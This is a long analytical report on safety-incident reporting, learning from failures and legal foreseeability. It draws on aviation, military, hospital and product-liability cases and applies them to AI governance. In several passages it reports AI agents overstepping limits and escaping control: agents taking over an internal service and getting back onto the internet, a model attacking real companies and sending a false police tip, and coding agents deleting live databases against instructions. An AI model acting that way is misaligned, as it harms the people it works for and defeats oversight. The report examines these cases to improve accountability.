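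In 1979, Captain Lowell Ferguson was supposed to land Western Airlines Flight 44 at Sheridan, Wyoming, but landed by mistake at the small airport in Buffalo. Nobody was hurt. In *Ferguson v. National Transp. Safety Bd* (1982), a federal appeals court nevertheless refused him the waiver, ruling that reckless conduct could not count as inadvertent. The court accepted that he did not know he was at the wrong airport, but held that he should have known his conduct showed gross disregard for safety.

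Mistaking one town's runway for another's is an honest error, but continuing to land without properly checking which town it is may not be. If the court was right that Ferguson was reckless, he would probably lose his protection under the European wording too, because landing an airliner at the wrong airport seriously compromises safety even when no one is hurt.

In less extreme cases, the American test protects fewer people than the European one. The NTSB, which also hears pilots' appeals against FAA penalties, has explained the test using a cup of coffee. According to Shackelford's *NTSB rejects ASRP waiver of sanction for D C ADIZ incursion*, a law firm's account of one appeal, someone who turns suddenly and spills the cup has acted inadvertently, but someone who puts it on the edge of a table has made a choice. Doing so is ordinary carelessness, well short of gross negligence.

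Even specialists disagree about which cases should be protected from punishment. In April 1991 a pilot took off from Addison Airport in Texas in worsening weather. A law judge thought the resulting violation was inadvertent and waived the penalty, but the NTSB reinstated it. *A system safety perspective of 'Gross Negligence'* (2023), a thesis at Lund University, concludes that Europe is unlikely ever to agree on one boundary between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. The European Commission found that its regulation had produced more and better reports, but that countries had difficulty applying the just culture rules.

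A pilot therefore can't be sure of immunity when deciding whether to file. Confidentiality probably matters more, since the pilot needs the waiver only if the FAA learns about the violation some other way.

### Two inquiries after a military crash

The US Air Force investigates serious aircraft accidents twice because learning from an accident can conflict with assigning blame for it. A safety board investigates first and can promise witnesses confidentiality. The Air Force may not use their confidential statements to discipline them. The military keeps the board's analysis internal and uses it to prevent further accidents. A second board then gathers evidence for lawsuits and disciplinary action and to inform the families, and the Air Force publishes this second board's report. The second board receives factual material from the safety board, such as flight data and maintenance records,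 but has to interview the witnesses again.

American courts have upheld this arrangement. An Air Force pilot injured while ejecting in 1973 sued the makers of his equipment, who asked for the confidential statements that witnesses had given the safety board. In *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the Air Force could withhold them.

When an air strike kills civilians, the military's main formal inquiry is the AR 15-6. An investigating officer who asks a targeting analyst why a school was on the target list cannot offer the protection given to witnesses in an aircraft crash investigation, and an honest answer might end the analyst's career. One likely reason for the difference is that the military has an obvious interest in preventing crashes, which destroy its aircraft and perhaps kill its crews, whereas foreign civilians suffer nearly all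 the harm from a mistaken strike.

A better reason not to promise confidentiality is that a strike might be a war crime, and the promise could help whoever committed it. Aircraft safety boards have a similar problem, and they can hand an investigation over to criminal investigators if they find signs of a crime. An inquiry into civilian deaths could follow the same rule.

In the Minab case, for example, a safety inquiry could have asked analysts in confidence why the 2019 note about the school never reached the main target database. A separate inquiry would have established the facts for Congress and the families. But the Pentagon is already withholding one report on Minab, and it could hide embarrassing facts in a second. Holding two inquiries would help only if the public report had a deadline that the command responsible for the strike couldn't extend.

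### Lawsuits and company secrets

In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) looks back on eight years of running the AI Incident Database and argues that companies have contributed little to a shared record mainly for legal reasons. A person suing over a defective product has to show harm, and an honest internal account of what went wrong is what their lawyer would look for. The risk became more concrete in March 2026, when a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with roughly 2,000 other cases waiting.

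Companies can reduce this risk by putting lawyers in charge of an inquiry. In the United States, *legal privilege* generally protects confidential communications with a lawyer made to get or give legal advice, and related rules protect documents prepared because of an expected lawsuit. The underlying facts are not privileged, so someone suing an AI company could demand the logs of what an agent did, but probably not a memo in which the company's lawyer explains which safeguards failed and why.

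Capital One could not rely on this protection after a 2019 data breach that affected more than 100 million people. Its law firm had hired the security company Mandiant to investigate. In 2020 a court ordered Capital One to hand over Mandiant's report, largely because the bank would have commissioned much the same work without any threat of a lawsuit. The bank had also shared the report with regulators and dozens of employees.

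Other companies could conclude that they should write less down and show it to fewer people. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods found in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* that lawyers often tell investigators to leave out recommendations, or not to write a report at all. This also hurts the company's own engineers, who may never get a clear account of what to fix.

McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. This could well prevent a repeat at that company, but competitors whose systems have the same fault would learn nothing. Victims would also know less than they do now.

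Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, shows how much a candid timeline can reveal. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police during testing. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. Other developers can use those dates to ask whether their own monitoring would take two months to detect a similar incident, but critics can just as easily use them to argue that Anthropic was slow.

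### What whistleblower laws protect

A whistleblower usually accuses a named organisation and needs protection from it, whereas a pilot who reports to NASA's ASRS describes a hazard, often including their own mistake, and NASA removes the names. NASA (2017) lists whistleblowing among the things ASRS is not for.

US law has barred airlines since 2000 from punishing employees who report safety violations, and Congress extended the rule to aircraft manufacturers in 2020. Employees who win their case can get their job and lost pay back. These remedies come only after the punishment, and a long dispute can do a lot of damage by itself. Federal employees have separate protections, but the FAA specialist in the Washington investigation did not speak until she had retired.

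California's SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers who work on assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

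This law would probably do little to protect the OpenAI employees who told Reuters about the German wiki. It does not list journalists among the recipients of protected disclosures, and it is hard to present agents taking over a dormant website as a catastrophic risk.

### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The closest thing to an ASRS for AI is the proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and others drafted it through the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations. On 4 August, the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) invited comments on the draft. Cybersecurity Dive notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had caused the best-known incidents, do not belong to the alliance.

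| | ASRS | SAFE, as drafted |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Individuals, mostly pilots | Member organisations |
| Who receives the report | NASA | SAFE itself, with governments as observers |
| What they report | Hazards and near misses, but not accidents or crimes | Break-ins, breaches of confidential information and some near misses |
| Deadline | 10 days, to qualify for the waiver | Four business days |
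| Protection | NASA removes names; the FAA waives some penalties | Confidentiality, but no immunity |
| What the public gets | A database and a newsletter | A preliminary report within 30 days "when appropriate", plus some shared tests and guidance |

Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that members would also have to preserve prompts, logs and records of which tools the agent used. They would have to report an incident even if the agent believed its environment was simulated, a requirement that would cover Claude Mythos 5's attack on a real company.

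SAFE's backers cite ASRS as their model, but they blur it with accident investigation. An Nvidia executive compared the software that records an agent's actions to a flight recorder. The NTSB uses flight recorders to investigate crashes, whereas ASRS relies mostly on written reports and does not accept reports of accidents. SAFE would mix the two approaches by collecting reports of serious break-ins and near misses through the same channel. The near-miss reports may be more valuable. In *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that nobody publishes anything when an agent probes a boundary and fails, although other organisations running similar systems need to know.

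Accascina's main criticism is that SAFE has no equivalent of NASA. Under the draft, governance would be independent and no single vendor should control the findings, but companies would still report their failures to an organisation built around companies like themselves. He also worries that a company might avoid publishing embarrassing findings by calling them a security risk. He proposes keeping reports confidential and making the lessons public, with narrow exceptions that the company could not decide alone.

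In September, Techzine's *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation* reported that the Linux Foundation was taking over the alliance from Nvidia, partly to give it a neutral home. This addresses the worry about Nvidia, though the foundation is not a public body. That month, the alliance's page *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments, and the exchange does not seem to have started taking reports by early December.

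The US government has also opened a voluntary channel. According to Hoefer, guidance published in October lets developers report incidents and near misses to three federal agencies. Two deal with security, and the third is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards and cannot fine AI companies. This makes NIST a more plausible candidate than an industry alliance for the role NASA plays in aviation, where it collects confidential safety reports.

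### Whether companies should get a pilot's immunity

Justin Flores, a reader of Accascina's article, replied that pilots use ASRS because it gives them limited immunity, and that lawmakers would struggle to justify offering AI companies the same immunity after the summer's escapes. He added that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft without the pilot's help, whereas outsiders often depend on an AI company for any information.

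His point about visibility is the more serious one. The FAA gives up little when it promises not to use a pilot's report, because it can still rely on radar. If a regulator promised not to use an AI company's report, it might have no other evidence, and the limited immunity would then be complete in practice. Pilots also risk their own lives and have usually made a single mistake in the air, whereas a company can weigh the cost of a safeguard for months, decide against it and profit from the decision.

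The argument for protection is that a company with nothing to gain from reporting will keep its facts to itself, and nobody can use evidence they don't know exists. Accascina replied to Flores that SAFE would at least provide a common record where none exists. The alliance thinks companies will take part without immunity because many already share information about cyberattacks. OpenAI and Anthropic published damaging accounts without immunity in 2026, so it is not always necessary. But OpenAI kept quiet about the wiki until outsiders found it, and it is unclear whether fear of lawsuits was the reason.

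Aviation has tried offering companies immunity, with mixed results. Under a separate FAA programme, an airline can usually avoid a fine if it promptly discloses a violation and fixes it. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed under the programme that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft. The FAA was too friendly with the airline, and a supervisor let it keep flying the aircraft, which made 1,451 more flights before the airline completed the inspections. The FAA proposed a $10.2 million fine only a year later, after two of its own inspectors had taken the problem to Congress.

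Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, looked at incident reporting in nine industries and found that systems rarely serve both learning and accountability. They suggest that separate systems may be necessary. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026) similarly recommends piloting legal protection for candid, early reports while requiring independent investigations of the most serious events.

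The best compromise would probably give employees strong protection and companies much less. An engineer who reports their own honest mistake should keep their job. A company could avoid a regulator's fine by promptly and fully reporting a near miss, but not if it left out something important or failed to fix the problem. Victims should keep their right to sue, since the FAA's waiver has never removed that right from people a pilot injures. Under such a rule, OpenAI could have avoided a fine for its agents' escape onto the internet on 26 May by reporting it within ten days, but it would have had no protection over the attack on Hugging Face in July.

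## Learning from incidents and how to measure it

Protecting people who report mistakes prevents harm only if someone acts on the reports. An organisation can acknowledge an accident, publish its causes and promise improvements, and still have the same accident a year later.

### Three tests

Outsiders can check for learning with three questions:

1. Did the organisation change its practice?
2. Did the same failure recur?
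3. Did other organisations with the same weakness change too?

The answers often differ within a single case.

| Incident | Practice changed? | Same failure again? | Did others change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An airliner nearly hits a mountain near Washington, 1974 | Yes, the airline warned its own pilots | No known repeat at that airline | No, and TWA Flight 514 hit the mountain six weeks later |
| First 737 MAX crash, 2018 | Partly: pilots got instructions, but MCAS stayed as it was | Yes, after 132 days | Airlines added the instructions, which did not save the second aircraft |
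| Waymo car passes a stopped school bus, 2025 | Yes, Waymo updated its software | Yes, at least once for a different reason | Unknown |
| OpenAI's agents take over an internal service, July 2026 | Yes, OpenAI rebuilt the service | Agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart | No, OpenAI had told only the software's maker |

If an organisation announces a change of practice as a promise to "strengthen training", outsiders have nothing to check. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule on severe alerts is better, because an auditor could look up each alert and see whether responders followed the rule.

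Whether a failure has recurred depends on how broadly one describes it. Waymo may have permanently fixed its software, but one of its cars still passed a school bus in January because of a remote assistant's mistake. An engineer could reasonably call this a different failure from the software fault, but a parent would not. The broader description is usually more useful, because a company that defines every fault narrowly will almost never record a repeat. By the same standard, the US military's mistaken strikes on civilians are repeats, even though each had its own chain of errors.

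Rare accidents also make it hard to tell whether safety has improved. Suppose a company has one serious accident of a certain kind every two years on average. Even if it changes nothing, it has about a 37% chance of having no such accident in the next two years, and about a 5% chance of having none in the next six.

AI developers can check a fix more quickly by running the corrected model through the recorded situation many times. If the old model misbehaved in one run out of ten and the fix changed nothing, 30 runs would all be clean only about 4% of the time. Anthropic's reruns of the Mythos 5 incident suggest this is practical, though a model that passes a replay could still fail in a slightly different situation.

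### Why report counts mislead

The number of incident reports can rise even when harm falls, because it also depends on the share of incidents that companies report. Suppose AI agents cause 100 harmful incidents one year and companies report 10% of them, so the regulator receives 10 reports. The next year the agents cause only 60 incidents, but a new law and better monitoring raise the share reported to 40%, so the regulator receives 24 reports.

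A company that discourages reports of harm can look safer while its systems get worse. The number of reports is the number of harmful events multiplied by the share that people report, so a count means little without a separate estimate of that share.

American hospitals have such an estimate because government reviewers periodically check patients' medical records for harm themselves. In the latest round, the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) studied 770 patients discharged in October 2018, all covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* reports that the reviewers found 299 harm events at 154 hospitals, which later provided information on 266 of them. Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025) reports that the hospitals' own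 reporting and monitoring systems had missed 49% of the events, and that it was unclear whether they had recorded another 16%.

Most of these events went unreported without hospital staff trying to hide them. In 46% of the missed cases, staff did not consider the event harm, usually because it was a known complication or side effect. Several hospitals required a report only for serious injury or death. As with AI incidents, narrow definitions excluded many cases before anyone had to decide whether to be candid about them.

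TechTarget reports that hospitals had recorded 94 of the events, investigated 17 and made improvements after 11. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* shows that government rules required hospitals to report 15 of the recorded events to outside authorities, but they reported only five.

The earlier round of reviews provides a real version of the example above. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* puts the share of Medicare patients harmed at 27% in October 2008, and it was still about a quarter ten years later. In a 2012 report, the inspector general found that hospitals had missed 86% of harm events. If each harmed patient counts as one event, hospitals went from recording about 38 events per 1,000 patients to recording at least 88. Someone who saw only the hospitals' records would think that care had become more than twice as dangerous, when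 the rate of harm had hardly moved. (The inspector general's overview calls the recent findings similar to the old ones, so the improvement in recording may be smaller than these figures suggest.)

An AI company could allow the same kind of check. Reviewers could draw a random sample of its agents' transcripts, look for harmful actions, and see how many were already in the company's incident log. If they found 20 and the log contained five, the company would be recording about a quarter of its incidents. METR and Redwood Research did something similar when they traced random messages to find out how much of the attack appeared in OpenAI's first set of transcripts. The method would miss harm that appears only later or outside the transcripts, such as harm to a user who acts on bad medical advice.

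### Airlines and the variety of causes

Researchers have also tried to measure learning from accidents directly. In *Learning from Complexity*, Haunschild and Sullivan (2002) studied accidents and less serious incidents at US airlines from 1983 to 1997 to see whether an airline improved more after events with many different kinds of causes or after events with similar causes.

They sorted causes into 23 categories, such as pilot error and maintenance error, and measured variety with the formula

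H = −Σ p<sub>i</sub> ln p<sub>i</sub>

where p<sub>i</sub> is the share of causes in category i. An accident with a single cause scores zero, and one with four causes of four different kinds scores 1.39. Two mechanical errors and a pilot error score lower than one mechanical error, one pilot error and one maintenance error, even though each accident has three causes. Haunschild and Sullivan then compared each airline's score over the previous three years with its rate of accidents and incidents in the following year. They had 1,781 observations, each covering one airline for one year.

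The average rate was 4.07 events per 100,000 departures. When the causes within individual events were more varied by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between airlines), the airline had 0.88 fewer events per 100,000 departures, about 22% of the average. When the causes were more varied across all its recent events, it had 1.66 fewer, about 41% of the average.

One airline executive gave an example of how an organisation might learn from accidents that seem unrelated. A pilot at his airline took off without de-icing the plane, and within a year a maintenance crew forgot to replace the drive covers on another plane's engines. Because the causes were so different, the airline's investigators looked for something the accidents had in common, rather than blaming the pilot for one and the mechanics for the other. They found that the airline's emphasis on leaving on time had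 made both the pilot and the mechanics hurry.

This is a correlation, and the effect of variety is hard to separate from the effect of experience because airlines with more past events also tended to have more varied ones. The benefit appeared mainly at airlines that flew few types of aircraft. The largest carriers showed no benefit from variety in their own accidents, though their accident rates fell as the whole industry gained experience. Even so, the results fit the argument for looking beyond the last person who made a mistake.

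### Whether failure teaches more than success

Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai compared learning from failure with learning from success in *Failing to Learn* (2010). They examined more than 4,600 rocket launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. Organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later. Madsen and Desai estimated that after a year, organisations kept 89% of what they had learned from a failure but only 34% of what they had learned from a success.

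These figures are less reliable than they look. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, showed that the usual statistical method produces evidence of learning even where none exists. They simulated 1,000 attempts, each with a constant 1% chance of failure, and then ran the standard regression, which predicts each result from the numbers of earlier successes and failures.

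A rocket company with these odds that never learns anything would still appear in the regression to learn from its failures. If its launches are grouped by how many failures came before them, every launch in a group succeeds until one fails, and that failure ends the group. Each failure therefore comes when the count of successes is at its highest for that group, so the regression associates more successes with a higher chance of failure. But the company's overall failure rate is not rising, so the regression has to offset this by estimating that past failures make another failure less likely.

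Running totals also make the usual test of statistical significance unreliable, so this false result passes it far more than the expected 5% of the time.

Bennett and Snyder then tried the method on US liver transplants. The standard regression found strong evidence of learning from deaths, but it found about twice as much in random data they had built to match. They ran a better test on more than 111,000 transplants, using only whether the previous patient at the same centre had died within a day. If that patient had died, the next one's risk of death was about 0.7 percentage points higher, on a base of just over 1%. Earlier deaths made no clear difference. Perhaps a temporary problem at a centre, such as a shortage of staff, sometimes affected two operations in a row.

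The journal that published the critique gave it a best-paper award in 2026, and the judges called the flaw "fundamental" in a statement on the Academy of Management page *Strategy Science Best Paper Award 2026*. The critique does not prove that rocket companies failed to learn. Bennett and Snyder cite Madsen and Desai's study as an example of the standard method, but note that extra controls and adjustments can weaken the bias. Until someone reanalyses the launches with a better test, the direction of the result is plausible but its size is doubtful. Bennett and Snyder also list the airline study, but their objection applies more to its counts of past accidents than to its measure of variety.

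### Near misses that look like successes

In 2002, foam insulation broke off during a launch of the space shuttle Atlantis and damaged one of its boosters. The mission succeeded, and NASA did little to follow up on the damage. A few months later, foam struck the shuttle Columbia, which broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. NASA then suspended shuttle flights, and a major investigation recommended 29 changes (University of Colorado Denver, *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success*, 2010). ScienceBlog reports that foam had struck the shuttle on at least seven launches before Columbia's final one.

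Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, used experiments to investigate why organisations ignore warnings from near misses. They asked NASA staff and students to judge managers of space projects, and varied how the projects turned out. Participants rated a manager whose project had escaped disaster by luck much like one whose project had simply succeeded. In another experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same failure data but told only one group about past near misses. That group felt safer and was more willing to take a risk.

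These results are stronger evidence of cause and effect than the airline and launch data, because the researchers controlled who received which information. But the results concern individual judgements about invented projects, not the accident rates of real organisations.

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that a near miss can make people either more or less willing to take risks. The effect depends on whether they see a disaster that did not happen or one that almost did. A homeowner whose house survives a hurricane may decide that it is sturdy and stay for the next one, but if a tree lands just beside the house, she may be persuaded to leave.

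Airlines seem to make the same distinction. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley studied US carriers in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (2016). According to The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016), the airlines improved after their own and other airlines' accidents, but responded to near misses only when the danger was obvious. Madsen still thought airlines paid more attention to near misses than any other industry.

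An organisation could counter this by using its reporting form to ask what stopped the event from being worse. The event is partly a success if a safeguard worked as designed, but if it was luck, the organisation should investigate as though the harm had happened. When AISI's agents tried to get malicious code into a public project, the last defence was a maintainer who refused it, and he was not a planned safeguard.

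### Hospitals that admitted their errors

Many companies fear that admitting mistakes will bring lawsuits. In 2001 the University of Michigan Health System began to test this. When its own investigation found a medical error, it admitted fault and offered compensation. Otherwise, it explained to the patient why it had found no error, and defended itself if the patient sued. It also used the investigations to improve care.

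*Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) compared 1,131 claims from before and after the change. New claims fell 36%, from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient visits and hospital stays. Lawsuits fell 65%, and liability costs fell 59% as a share of the hospital's revenue. The typical time to resolve a claim fell from 1.36 years to just under a year.

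Kachalia and colleagues warn that they cannot show the programme caused these changes, because they had no comparison hospital and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the later years. The hospital also had its own insurer and could settle claims in its own name, which made admissions easier than they would be for many doctors. The safest conclusion is that full disclosure did not lead to the large rise in costs that lawyers had feared.

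The study also did not measure whether fewer patients were hurt. Claims can fall because care improves or because patients who receive an honest explanation decide not to sue. The share of claims that ended in compensation fell too, from about 50% to 43%. *Patient characteristics of, and remedial interventions for, complaints and medico-legal claims* reviews 17 studies of ways to reduce complaints and claims, five of them on programmes like Michigan's. None measured patient deaths or injuries.

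An AI company should not assume that it would save money as Michigan did. Patients usually know that something has gone wrong, whereas two of the companies that Claude models broke into had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them. Telling people about harm they would never have discovered could well increase claims, though it is still the right thing to do.

### Following up recommendations

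An investigating agency can track whether its recommendations are followed long before there are enough accidents to measure whether safety has improved. The NTSB publishes the status of each recommendation, and has often said that recipients act favourably on more than 80% of them. It recently found a third of the FAA's responses on the Washington collision unacceptable, but that figure covers only a few months of early responses. It is not directly comparable with the 80% figure, which covers decades of mostly settled recommendations.

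Acceptance rates also give every recommendation equal weight. An agency that accepts nine recommendations to reprint manuals and rejects one to refit a fleet of aircraft scores 90%, even though the refit might have prevented most of the deaths. Acceptance rates don't reflect delay either. If airlines have to install ADS-B In by 2031, the NTSB may be able to count its recommendation as a success 23 years after first making it.

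After finding that hospitals missed so much harm, the inspector general made four recommendations to two federal health agencies, which agreed with three. The tracker in HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* lists those three as open and unimplemented. The fourth closed in November 2025, also unimplemented. Tracking did not get the agencies to act, but it let anyone see that they had not carried out even the recommendations they accepted.

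AI companies mostly write their own corrective steps, and no outside body keeps a public list of which ones they have completed. Keeping such a list would take little technical expertise. It could start with the promises that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI made in the summer of 2026.

### Repeated failures in AI

In July 2025 a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted the live database of a customer who had told it not to make any changes. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began separating test databases from live ones. About nine months later, another company's agent deleted PocketOS's live database.

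Unlike Replit's agent, the PocketOS agent had to find an access token first, but in both cases an agent that was supposed to be doing development work could destroy live data without anyone's approval. Replit seems to have changed its practice, while the wider industry failed to act on a well-publicised warning. Two cases cannot show whether such deletions are becoming more common per task, since companies were also giving agents far more work by 2026.

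Better records might help organisations learn from incidents. Wei and Heim point out that most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society. They contrast this with a database of American dam failures, which draws on federal programmes, professional organisations and the engineers.

### Which practices seem to matter

None of these studies compares similar organisations with and without independent investigators, public reports or protection for people who report incidents, so ranking these practices takes some judgement.

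Publishing the causes of incidents is the best-supported practice. Airlines improved after other airlines' accidents, and Anthropic searched its own records because OpenAI had published. Publishing probably matters even more in AI, where many companies build on the same few models. A report that an agent "behaved unexpectedly" gives other developers little to fix, so reports have to include the conditions that allowed the failure.

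Independent analysis probably comes next. Haunschild and Sullivan's results support looking for many kinds of causes, and an outsider has less reason to stop at the explanation that suits the company. METR and Redwood, for example, corrected the accepted account of the motive for the Hugging Face attack, though this is only one case.

Near-miss data is useful only if someone is responsible for treating it as a warning. The FAA had years of such data before the Washington collision and did not act on it. A company that collects thousands of alerts and reviews none of them could fail in the same way.

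Protecting reporters clearly helps analysts learn about mistakes that no instrument records. The evidence that it reduces accidents is weaker, because aviation introduced it alongside better aircraft, training and air traffic control. A regulator that introduces such protection should expect reports to rise at first and should say so in advance, or critics may mistake the rise for a sign that the policy has failed.

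Much of this evidence may carry over poorly to AI. Schulze, Barlow and Angus point out in *Learning from Failed Innovation Experiments* that most evidence of learning from failure comes from settings where failures are rare and their causes fairly clear. AI agents fail often, and even their developers can misread the causes, as Anthropic did before retracting much of its explanation six weeks later. By the time investigators understand a failure, the company may already have replaced the model.

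A regulator could produce better evidence than any of these studies by running an experiment. It could publish the causes of a randomly chosen half of low-risk near misses immediately and the rest three months later, then measure how soon other developers' systems stopped making each mistake. It would have to exclude any fault that could seriously hurt someone during the delay.

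## Foreseeability and the claim that nobody could have known

An organisation that calls an accident unforeseeable is denying both that anyone deserves blame for it and that anyone missed a chance to prevent it. The excuse depends on a short argument:

1. Nobody could have predicted this particular act.
2. People deserve blame for a harm only if they could have predicted it.
3. So nobody deserves blame.

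Often nobody could have predicted the exact harm an autonomous system caused, but that doesn't clear the organisation of blame. Suppose a supermarket leaves a puddle of cooking oil in an aisle overnight, and the next morning a customer slips on it and breaks her hip. Nobody could have predicted who would fall, at what time or which bone she would break, but the supermarket is plainly to blame. Unforeseeability is a plausible defence only if nobody could have predicted harm of that general kind, and with autonomous systems people often could have.

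People also call an event unforeseeable when it was only *unforeseen*, meaning that nobody expected it. A manager who never reads the maintenance reports will miss many problems that a careful manager in the same job might have foreseen.

"Nobody knew" can also mean that no single person had all the facts, even though the organisation's staff collectively did. The Bank of New England tried a version of this defence in the 1980s, after it failed to file legally required reports on a customer who repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by handing over several smaller cheques at once. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a US federal appeals court approved an instruction telling the jury that the bank knew the sum of what its employees knew. Other courts have been wary of using this rule to prove that a company meant to break the law. The rule is fairer for deciding whether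 a company could have prevented an accident, because companies can choose how their staff share information.

### The kind of harm and the way it happened

Most accident claims allege negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. In 1951 the crew of the ship *Wagon Mound* carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding, caught fire and badly damaged the wharf. An English case from 1921 had made careless people responsible for all the direct results of their actions, foreseeable or not. The Privy Council rejected that rule in *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961). The trial judge had found that the ship's operator could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water. Oil fouling the wharf's slipways was foreseeable, but that is a different kind of harm from fire, so the operator did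 not have to pay for the fire damage.

Two years later, in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, explained how much of an accident a person has to foresee. Post Office workers in Edinburgh had gone for a tea break and left an open manhole under a tent, with lit paraffin lamps around it. Two boys, aged eight and ten, took a lamp to explore. It fell down the hole and exploded, severely burning the younger boy. The experts agreed that nobody would have expected an explosion, and a lower court rejected the boy's claim because the "combination of circumstances" that caused it was so unforeseeable. The House of Lords overturned that decision because anyone could have foreseen that a child playing with a lamp might burn himself. Lord Reid held that it was no defence that a known source of danger had "behaved in an unpredictable way".

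Deciding what counts as the same kind of harm is difficult. In the Court of Appeal's *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company Limited* (1963), decided nine months after the Edinburgh case, a cover had fallen into a vat of extremely hot liquid. A minute or two later, a chemical reaction that nobody knew about made the liquid erupt and burn a worker. The court treated the eruption as a different danger from the foreseeable splash, and the worker lost. It is hard to see why a surprising eruption should defeat the worker's claim when a surprising explosion made no difference to the boy's. Merrills, a law lecturer who reviewed the cases a little over ten years after the *Wagon Mound* decision, thought that judges had brought back some of the refinements it was supposed to have removed.

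An unlucky combination of events has sometimes worked as a defence. In 1939 the British submarine *Thetis* sank during trials, killing 99 men. Paint had blocked a small test hole that should have shown the crew that a torpedo tube was open to the sea. As the Privy Council recounts, one judge accepted that the shipbuilder had been careless but excused the company because the deaths came from an "extraordinary and unforeseeable combination of circumstances".

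Whether harm counts as foreseeable also depends on who gathers the evidence. In 1961 the Privy Council found that the Sydney fire was unforeseeable. The owners of two other ships damaged in the fire brought their own case, with better evidence about furnace oil, and in 1966 the Privy Council decided that the *Wagon Mound*'s engineer should have recognised a small but real risk of fire. Ignoring that risk was negligent because stopping the spill would have cost nothing. The wharf's owner had little reason to argue in the 1961 case that the fire was foreseeable, because its own welders had carried on working above the oil.

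### Defective products

Under *strict liability*, a victim does not have to prove that anyone was careless. Someone injured when their new kettle explodes has to show that the kettle was defective and that the defect caused the injury, however careful the manufacturer was.

Foreseeability still matters in product liability claims, which supposedly don't depend on fault. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, calls a product's design defective when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its "foreseeable risks". A company can therefore argue that nobody could have foreseen what its software would do.

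European Union law still explicitly allows manufacturers to argue that nobody could have known about a defect. The new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), treats software as a product and applies to products that companies put on the market after 8 December 2026. Under Article 11, a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

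This test is much harder to meet than showing that the company's own engineers did not know. In 1997 the EU's top court held that the previous directive's version of the defence refers to the most advanced knowledge available, whatever is normal in the industry. The knowledge must be accessible, however, and an adviser to the court gave the example of research by someone in Manchuria, published only in Chinese in a local journal, which a European manufacturer could not reasonably be expected to have read.

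The new directive also covers knowledge that emerges while a product is still under the manufacturer's control, which includes any period in which the manufacturer can send it updates. Suppose a company sells a household robot in January, a university reports a fault in its software in March, and the fault injures someone in June. On the more natural reading, the company cannot rely on what scientists knew in January, because it could have sent a correction in April. But the directive joins the time of sale and the period of control with "or", so a manufacturer may argue that ignorance at the time of sale is enough.

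In 1995 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on a reused mineral-water bottle that had burst and injured a child. The court rejected the defence that the bottler could not have found the tiny crack in that bottle. Even if that was true, the industry knew that some bottles had such cracks. A similar defence might fail for an AI company that could not have predicted a particular harmful output but knew that its model sometimes produced them.

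The directive leaves some important gaps. Member states may remove the defence, but any new law doing so must cover specific categories of product and serve the public interest. Only individuals can claim, and not for property or data used exclusively for work. PocketOS and Hugging Face could not have claimed under the directive even if both attacks had happened in Europe after it took effect.

### California's AB 316

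In October 2025 California's governor signed AB 316, which bars one version of the excuse that nobody could have known. Under the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". According to *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's office, the bill's author wanted to ensure "accountability in cases where AI causes harm".

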